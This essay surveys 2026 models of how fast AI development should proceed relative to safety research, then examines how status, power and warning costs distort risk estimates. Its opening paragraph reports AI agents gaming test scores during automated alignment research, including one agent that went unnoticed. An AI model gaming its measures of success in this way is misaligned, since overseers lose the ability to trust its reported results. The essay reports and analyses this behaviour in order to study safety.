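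Designing good tests for faults that don't yet have them looks more valuable. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. A test can make a problem clear to leaders and let agents start on a solution almost immediately. A developer that would never wait three years for a fix might still adopt one ready in three days, so this work depends less on the halt assumption than explanation alone does. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that agents could help produce evidence of danger, which might also persuade leaders to wait.

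A poor test could do harm, however, by making a fix appear to work when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that when agents tried to improve a single test score, the gains did not carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Monitors caught those cases, but people can miss similar ones. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the measure of success. People should therefore not put off checking the tests and the agents' work either.

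Research with long lead times should also start now, since having more agents doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for three weeks. The same applies to philosophical questions if progress depends on people thinking them through step by step. Better agents may eventually make this work easier too, and Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers at judging proposals. But waiting for those agents is a bet that they will arrive and finish the work before a developer deploys a system that needs the answers.

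## Models of how fast AI should advance while safety research continues

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing gains in AI capability so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He thought this could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea, and that critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms.

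Whether waiting an extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous the wait is and how much researchers learn during it. Several models from 2026 quantify both.

### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, so 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11% here. This probability is close to H when H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. When H is 1.39, the probability is 75%, and doubling H raises it only to 94%.

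In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided the danger from AI into two parts, as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. State hazard is the danger per month of having AI of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows.

Suppose a developer takes two years instead of one to reach the same capability, and nobody learns anything about safety along the way. The developer goes through the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't change, but it spends twice as long with each model, which doubles the total state hazard. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the existing models are still there.

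### What a month of delay is worth

A pause therefore needs to produce knowledge that protects later models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for its value. If the developer later carries on exactly as it would have done, each month of a short pause lowers cumulative hazard by about

*m* × *A* − *w*.

Here *A* is the hazard still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the monthly state hazard of the most capable model so far. In Gan's main scenario, *m* is 0.086, and at the start *A* is 1.39 and *w* is 0.002, so the first month of a pause lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Pausing later in development helps less, because the current model is more dangerous and less hazard remains for research to reduce. By month 16 of an 18-month development period, a pause raises cumulative hazard. If safety research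 achieved nothing, *m* would be zero and a pause would only add state hazard.

The formula leaves out the growth of computing power. A developer that pauses resumes with more computing power and can get through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learned anything during it, but a pause that began after about month 13 would raise it. The calculation assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a developer takes it quickly. If rushed steps are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk.

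### The scenario behind three of the papers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same scenario in two companion papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). All three papers date from November 2026 and share an author, a model and most of their numbers, so their agreement is not independent support for a conclusion.

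Many of the numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the example, AI advancing at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts at almost every mental task, and the probability that people lose control of it during that time is 75%. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, that probability would fall to 40%.

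Gan treats this cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that a month of safety research must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Safety research is productive in this scenario because of how Gan interpreted someone else's forecast, and nobody has measured how much hazard it removes. Gan also reports results for a starting probability of 25%, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%.

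At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and three quarters of the hazard occurs in the last three months.

### Limiting both danger and delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both that the combined monthly hazard from all three leading companies will never exceed about 5% and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late. A longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up.

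Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them would take about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, so it could succeed even if research went somewhat slower. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

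Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it, and safety research gets the rest. The probability of catastrophe is 8% if productivity is at the 69% minimum and 2% if it is at the assumed level. The drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months.

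If safety research is less productive than expected, the consequences depend on the kind of rule. If a regulator enforces the hazard limit by slowing the developer down, the longest delay grows from 12 months at the assumed productivity to 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes how the developer divides its computing power, the dates stay the same and the danger varies. In one example, the rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power and raises safety research to 25%. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because its main effect is to keep dangerous models around for longer.

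These results also assume that what researchers learn from early models still protects later ones. Christiano expected safety work to be most valuable late, but Gan finds that this alone doesn't justify a late pause. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the beginning, since early knowledge protects everything that follows. The best time moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as capability rises. Waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

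### Who gives up the computing power

More computing power for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, while taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but prolongs state hazard. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks taking it from which source would reduce hazard more per unit of service customers lose.

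In the main comparison, customers can lose about two months' worth of service over the development period. This allows safety research to rise from 5% to about 15% of computing power throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the effort at the start, when more than a third of computing power goes to safety, lowers it to 51% with the same loss of service. Also allowing the regulator to slow capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. If the probability starts at 25%, concentrating safety research early lowers it to 14%.

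Slowing capability research becomes the better choice if customers have already given up a lot of computing power, or if they couldn't use the computers that become free once the research is finished. But if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, slowing is a poor way to reduce hazard, because the longer exposure outweighs the extra learning. Taking computing power from customers then reduces hazard more.

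Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the main comparison, not knowing how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 points of risk, as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it might, the added risk can reach 5.9 points. Safety work that advances capability reduces a plan's cost and delay, so a regulator who knew about it could have chosen more safety work.

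### Three companies in a race

In those two papers, a single developer obeys a regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies, each of which chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market but adds to a danger that all three share, and each company considers only its own losses.

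| Situation | Share for capability research | Time needed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the best share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies chose 50%, so the speed of the race is an assumption. The paper contributes an estimate of how much they would slow down without competition. The common rule maximises only the companies' joint value, so it leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe and would probably be stricter if it included them. When the probability for racing companies is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

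Risk falls much less if only one company adopts the slow pace. Its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. In late September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they advance. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk but wouldn't slow the race.

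### When rivals hold themselves back

Fudenberg and Koh find that competing firms may limit their own speed without a regulator. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

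A firm's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival advances, with α larger than β. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below that figure, racing is worth the danger and the firms can't sustain a slower pace. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, so a race can continue until the hazard exceeds this higher figure. When the hazard is between the two figures, the firms may race or keep to the threshold, depending on what each expects the other to do.

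With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, the outcome changes with the speed of safety progress.

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing is possible if the hazard is at least | Racing is possible if the hazard is at most | Outcome when the hazard is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress encourages restraint because firms don't have to slow down as much to keep to the threshold. Firms also have more reason to hold back when the danger is greater or when they are more patient. But a leading firm that starts far enough above the threshold keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

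Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop a model for months before anyone sees it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking progress inside companies.

The firms in this model always know where the threshold is, but real company leaders might judge it by the problems they can see. If illegible problems put the true threshold lower, firms that kept to the apparent one would be in danger without knowing it.

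Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about competition. In that model, the first to deploy wins almost everything, and a catastrophe harms both rivals equally, whoever causes it. Even an enormous danger doesn't deter a developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway, because it can't escape the catastrophe by waiting. The key difference is that the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce its own danger by holding back, at least until its rival catches up, while a firm in Tan's model can't.

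### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) against the deaths it might prevent. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that medicine developed by superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

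Waiting is usually an option too. It lets safety improve, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, 1 in 40 people die each year and safety research lowers the risk of a fatal launch at a steady rate *s*. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk falls to 0.025/(0.025 + *s*).

| Rate of safety progress per year, *s* | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
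|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | None |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years |
| 10 | 0.25% | 6 months |

In his fuller analysis, Bostrom finds that the longest wait is needed when safety improves at an intermediate rate. Waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it improves very quickly. For most of the model's settings, he recommends a delay of less than ten years. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

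These results depend heavily on what one values. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. Replacing 0.025 with 0.001 in the simplified model then lengthens the best wait from 9 years to 39 when *s* is 0.1, although the technology is the same. In Bostrom's own analysis, caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, because the extra centuries of life then count for less. A better quality of life after launch favours an earlier launch.

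According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also planned to study the timing that would minimise existential risk, but set this aside. His paper can therefore recommend a launch that raises the probability of catastrophe. In the forum comments, one reader feared that people would quote the calculation to support faster development even though it assumes away most moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people might be one part of a more complex moral view, and is worth studying separately.

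### When more safety knowledge makes developers faster

In Gan's model, racing companies speed up when safety research becomes more productive, because less hazard remains for each month of delay to remove. The paper reports the risk both before and after the companies speed up.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep a 50% research share | Research share they choose | Resulting risk |
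|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the assumed level | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| The assumed level | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research is 1.25 times as productive as assumed, the direct effect lowers risk by 12 points, and the companies' response raises it by 3. Across the three higher productivity levels, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit, so total risk still falls. The companies also speed up when safety research is *less* productive, because a month of delay then teaches them less.

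The offset is much smaller than in Trammell's model, because Gan's companies all stop at the same level of capability, and the most they can do is reach it sooner. Raising their research share from 50% to the maximum of 95% gets them there only about three and a half months earlier. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once they reach that level. If the companies went on to build even more dangerous systems, the offset could be larger.

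More productive safety research also speeds up a developer under Gan's hazard limit, because the rule lets it advance as fast as its safety knowledge allows. Total risk falls because the developer spends fewer months at the same maximum hazard. When a regulator fixes the shares of computing power, more productive safety research doesn't change the speed unless safety work also advances capability.

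In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves speed up exactly as much as the threshold does, which adds no danger. Racing firms already move at full speed, so safety progress can only make them safer or lead them to slow down.

In the simplified version of Bostrom's model, a safety fix can shorten the wait before launch without lowering the risk at launch. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and a single fix halves the initial risk from 50% to 25%. The best time to launch is still when the risk reaches 20%, so the wait shrinks from 9 years to about 2. By Bostrom's standard this is an improvement, because more people live to benefit. A fix that cut the initial risk to 10% would lead to an immediate launch at that lower risk, and a lasting increase in *s* would also lower the risk at launch. Binder adds that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept larger gambles than would be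 rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every part of the hazard by the same proportion, so the model leaves out Dai's illegible problems. If Gan's companies finished three and a half months sooner, researchers would have that much less time to work on those problems.

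## How status and power distort estimates of risk

Models of how fast AI should advance need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much a month of safety research reduces risk. People have to estimate these numbers by judgement, and many of those who know most about AI have jobs, money or reputations that depend on the answer. Their estimates could be biased even if they answer honestly.

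### The reward for trying to do good

In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Wei Dai describes how people who sincerely want to do good can come to underestimate the harm they might cause. Almost everyone cares about status, and people often gain it for trying to do good before all the consequences are known. Dai thinks this is partly unavoidable, because early recognition keeps people motivated and gives them the influence they need. But people who care about status also want to appear to do good, and acknowledging a serious possible harm often means admitting that their work does less good, on average, than it seems to. This gives them a reason to persuade others, and perhaps themselves, that the risk is smaller than it is.

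The behavioural effect of a safety fix is especially easy to play down because nobody can observe it beforehand. Suppose a fix lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the developer keeps to its plans, but raises it by 3 points if the developer responds by taking more risk. The fix then raises expected risk if the chance of that response is above 40%. A researcher who puts the chance at 50% should expect the fix to add half a point of risk. If the researcher's estimate drifts down to 30%, which colleagues could not easily show to be wrong, the fix seems to remove half a point, and at 10% it seems to remove 1.5 points.

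Dai separates this from two better-known explanations of how good intentions lead to harm, which he considers incomplete. One is that power corrupts, so a founder's motives get worse as the company becomes important. The other is that some people want power from the start and use altruism as an excuse. Dai's mechanism doesn't require bad motives or power, so it can affect a junior researcher who wants to help and also wants colleagues to admire the work.

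The explanations call for different responses. Pointing out an overlooked danger may change a sincere researcher's plans, but it will do little to influence someone who only pretends to care. Limits on a chief executive's power might restrain a corrupt one, but they don't change the junior researcher's incentives.

Power could also distort estimates without corrupting anyone. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies in which people who felt powerful, or had been prompted to think about power, tended to be more optimistic about risks and readier to take them. A short prompt in a laboratory is a poor substitute for running a company, though. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) also failed to replicate a related finding that standing in an expansive pose makes people take more risks. Their 200 participants said they felt more powerful after such a pose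 but did not gamble more. Posing is a different way of making people feel powerful, so this result doesn't refute the 2006 studies, but it is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

### Estimates of Space Shuttle failure

A better-documented case comes from NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

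The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. Under the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was about 22%. Under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was 0.025%. A loss within 25 flights was therefore about 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

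| Who gave the estimate | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre that oversaw the engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers put the risk at less than a thirtieth of what NASA's engineers estimated, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers. The pattern fits the idea that people give lower estimates when they have more to lose from a high one. But there are only four estimates, some from informal conversations, and the groups also differed in what they knew.

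Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they were barely communicating with their own engineers. Dai's mechanism could make both explanations true, since people who need a low figure may come to believe it. Feynman's evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

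The space shuttle program shows how officials can keep a low estimate of risk despite warning signs. On a flight before the Challenger disaster, hot gas eroded one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Officials also treated each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. NASA's Teri Hamlin later recalculated the risk using thirty years of experience and found that it had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes (*Shuttle Risk Progression*, 2011).

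The engineers were too optimistic as well. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's estimate of the risk on the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report carried by collectSPACE gives the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. If these figures are right, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand. The collectSPACE figures could be somewhat too high, since they imply only a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all have returned safely, but even then the engineers may have been badly wrong despite being much less biased than the managers.

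### The cost of giving a warning

People may keep quiet about a danger even when they believe in it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, on why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters. In one study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half would have to warn under their own names, and half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

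Unlikely dangers are harder to warn about than likely ones, because the person who gives the warning will probably look wrong afterwards. Caviola and colleagues asked another 539 people about a possible storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths was almost the same, but people worried more about being blamed for warning of the unlikely storm (4.39 against 3.65). Those who read about the unlikely storm were also more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

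The same fear of criticism appeared among people closer to real decisions. In a study of 500 AI researchers, participants worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely but moderate one (3.56 against 2.96), even though both were equally important to prepare for. The worry is realistic, because people judged a warning less justified if the disaster did not happen, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers.

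These studies measure what people say they would do in an imagined situation. The effects are moderate, and even the people who had to give their names leaned slightly towards warning about the virus. The experimenters also gave participants the probabilities, so the results are evidence that people hold back warnings, but they are little evidence of whether people talk themselves into lower estimates.

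Critics who suspect that a popular safety fix will backfire have a hard case to make, because the benefit is easy to demonstrate while the harm depends on what a company might do in two years. If they persuade people to shelve the fix and nothing bad happens, colleagues may remember only the wasted work.

### What people inside AI companies say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements from AI companies understate what their leaders believe, as we would expect from the *Crying wolf* studies. But outsiders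 can't check his account of private conversations.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right. He kept his shares in OpenAI, however, and his warning also brought him attention, with over 115 million views of his post within about a day. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that competition had already distorted Anthropic's safety work.

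Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He said he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He considered current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

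Hubinger wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Both statements are evidence that not everyone at an AI company hides the danger.

However, Hubinger has incentives to give both higher and lower estimates. A frightening estimate could alarm customers and regulators, but it could also make Anthropic's technology look powerful to investors, and it makes alignment research, his own field, look more important. His figure is fairly close to other researchers' estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI.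 Because Hubinger's estimate covers only a decade, it is more pessimistic than it looks next to these, but it can be explained without a special motive.

His estimate also covers AI as a whole, whereas Dai's mechanism concerns the harm people might do through their *own* work. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% might believe that their research lowered it from 12%, or might worry that it raised it from 8%. A safety researcher loses little by being frank about the total risk, and may even earn respect. Saying "my research probably made this worse" would be much harder, and that admission is the one that matters for judging safety fixes.

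Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's AI models), writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that for a long time he minimised colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he gave it up after ChatGPT came out. This is a first-hand report of the self-deception about risk that Dai describes, although the motive Bengio mentions is love of the work, not status. Bengio is also recalling his past thinking after changing his mind, and such memories can be unreliable.

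Bengio urges researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He argues that safety work there isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of releasing the next model. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

His experience gives researchers who stay a good reason to question their judgement, but it doesn't show that expected risk would fall if they left. If a company carried on at the same speed without them, its models would probably be less safe. Leaving would help if it slowed the company, pushed governments to act, or let the researchers do more good elsewhere. How people would respond is uncertain, which also makes safety fixes hard to judge.

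Bengio has a stake in the decision too. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. He also writes that LawZero and groups like it need more people. This doesn't make him wrong, but readers who discount company employees' views because of their jobs should discount his too.

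Even without distortion, researchers who resign would estimate the risk differently from those who stay. Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and the three most worried resign. The average estimate is 33% among those who left and 5% among those who stayed, although nobody's job has influenced their judgement. A gap between the two groups is therefore poor evidence of bias in either.

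### Biases towards alarm and inaction

An organisation that works on a danger can raise more money if donors think the danger is large, and a dramatic estimate attracts far more attention than a dull one. Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public will take a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also agrees with the software engineer Bryan Cantrill that technologists who spread such fear are irresponsible.

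Gold is right that the number sounds more scientific than it is. But without a track record, 10% is as likely to be too low as too high, unless there is another reason to expect an error in one direction. Leaving out the number might not help, because readers would have to guess what "a serious risk" meant. Research on weather warnings, reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability. Caviola and colleagues also found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said how likely the danger was. Weather forecasts have an advantage, though, because people can check thousands of them against what happened.

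Even an honest person may give more warnings than others can use. A comment on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a warning, and neighbours for whom it is only ten times as bad. If there is a 5% chance of a wolf, it is worth calling for help, but not worth the neighbours coming. After enough false alarms, they may ignore him even when a wolf is there. Someone who cares above all about extinction is in the shepherd's position when talking to a politician who has to pay for precautions.

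Fear of causing harm can also stop useful work. An essay on LessWrong argued that people worried about AI risk were giving up valuable opportunities for fear of speeding up AI. Some kept research secret, and others avoided joining AI companies or gaining credentials in the field. In the comments, the writer blamed several biases: people fear making the danger worse more than they value reducing it, they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to do, and fear makes uncertain harms seem more plausible than equally uncertain benefits.

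Suppose a project has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 20% chance of raising it by 1 point. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.3 points. Someone who weighs harm they cause three times as heavily as harm they prevent will reject it, because 3 × 0.2 is more than 0.5. Rejecting the project may feel cautious, but it leaves the expected risk 0.3 points higher than going ahead would.

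A commenter replied in favor of weighing each case, including the danger of speeding up AI, since some projects speed it up a lot for very little benefit. The commenter sometimes held back an idea that others would have to discover anyway before building powerful AI, and returned to it once others had published it. The commenter said these decisions were stressful and that they would never know whether they had made the right ones.

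People with either bias may misjudge Dai's argument about legible problems. It gives someone who is afraid of doing harm a respectable reason to drop useful work. Someone who has built a career on legible problems has a lot to lose by accepting it, and may be too quick to find fault with it.

### How far to correct an estimate

An incentive to reassure people makes reassurance weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't make it evidence of danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer always calls a safe model safe, but also calls a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. When the developer says the model is safe, the outsider should lower the 30% to about 26%. If the developer would have called any model safe, the outsider should stay at 30%. If the developer says the model is dangerous, the outsider should believe it, because this developer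 never calls a safe model dangerous.

The correction depends on the 80%, which is how often the developer would reassure people about a dangerous model. An outsider can't work out that number just from knowing that the developer makes money from releases. It may be high at one company and low at another with the same financial interests, because people differ in honesty and some already allow for their own bias. When someone has incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk, as Hubinger does, an outsider can't even be sure which way to adjust.

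Taking the midpoint between opposing estimates doesn't solve the problem. The geometric mean of the Shuttle managers' and engineers' estimates is about 1 in 3,000. If the later figure of about 1 in 10 is right, the risk was higher than either side estimated, and the engineers' estimate was much closer to it than this compromise.

Experience can show how much to correct a risk estimate, but a correction that suits one project may not suit another. Benjamin and colleagues compared the total early risk of several rockets with the part that came from known dangers. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, 5 for the Shuttle, 3 for the American Atlas, and about 1 for Delta, which built on an older rocket. These ratios reflect dangers overlooked for any reason, not only bias. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

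Examining the reasons for an estimate is usually better than adjusting it for the estimator's motives. Feynman speculated about NASA's funding motives, but his case against the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 did not depend on them. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, and engineers had apparently solved many of the problems. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, far above the managers' figure.

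It is harder to check this way how an AI safety fix changes companies' behaviour. A researcher can still state how much sooner they expect a company to release a model because of the fix, and which past releases support that expectation. Others can then dispute the evidence without deciding whether the researcher is vain, frightened or greedy.

### Remedies

Dai suggests that people who want to do good regularly ask themselves and others which risks they may be overlooking or playing down. When he tried this on his own writing, his list of possible harms included spreading mistaken ideas, speeding up AI capabilities relative to safety, and having readers take a reasonable idea too far. He also listed being the first to discuss an idea but developing it less vigorously than someone else would have, a problem for which he had found no remedy. Making such a list takes little effort and can reveal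 a danger the writer had forgotten, but it will help less with dangers the writer has a strong reason not to see.

Dai also proposes giving some people the specific job of managing risk, so that they gain status by finding problems. The Shuttle programme did something similar for its flight software, where a separate group took an adversarial attitude towards the developers and tested the software as a customer would. Errors found in this testing were treated as serious, and unexpected ones had turned up only about six times. Feynman found none of the gradual self-deception in the software work that he had seen with the seals and engines, even though the same agency was in charge.

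But a risk officer needs influence as well as independence. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials argued that the Shuttle's risk was much lower because those rockets carried no crews. Managers also suggested cutting back software tests that had been successful, to save money. An accurate warning might have as little effect at OpenAI, where senior leaders can reject the advice of the group that recommends safeguards.

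Risk officers can be biased too. If people blame them for every accident but never for stopping useful work, they'll tend to stop too much work. To judge safety fixes well, they would have to be accountable for both the harm that follows when they approve a fix and the protection lost when they delay one.

Some researchers prefer to evaluate AI risk from outside the companies. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Outside evaluators don't profit when a model comes out on time, but they may depend on the company for access, which gives them some reason to avoid offending it.

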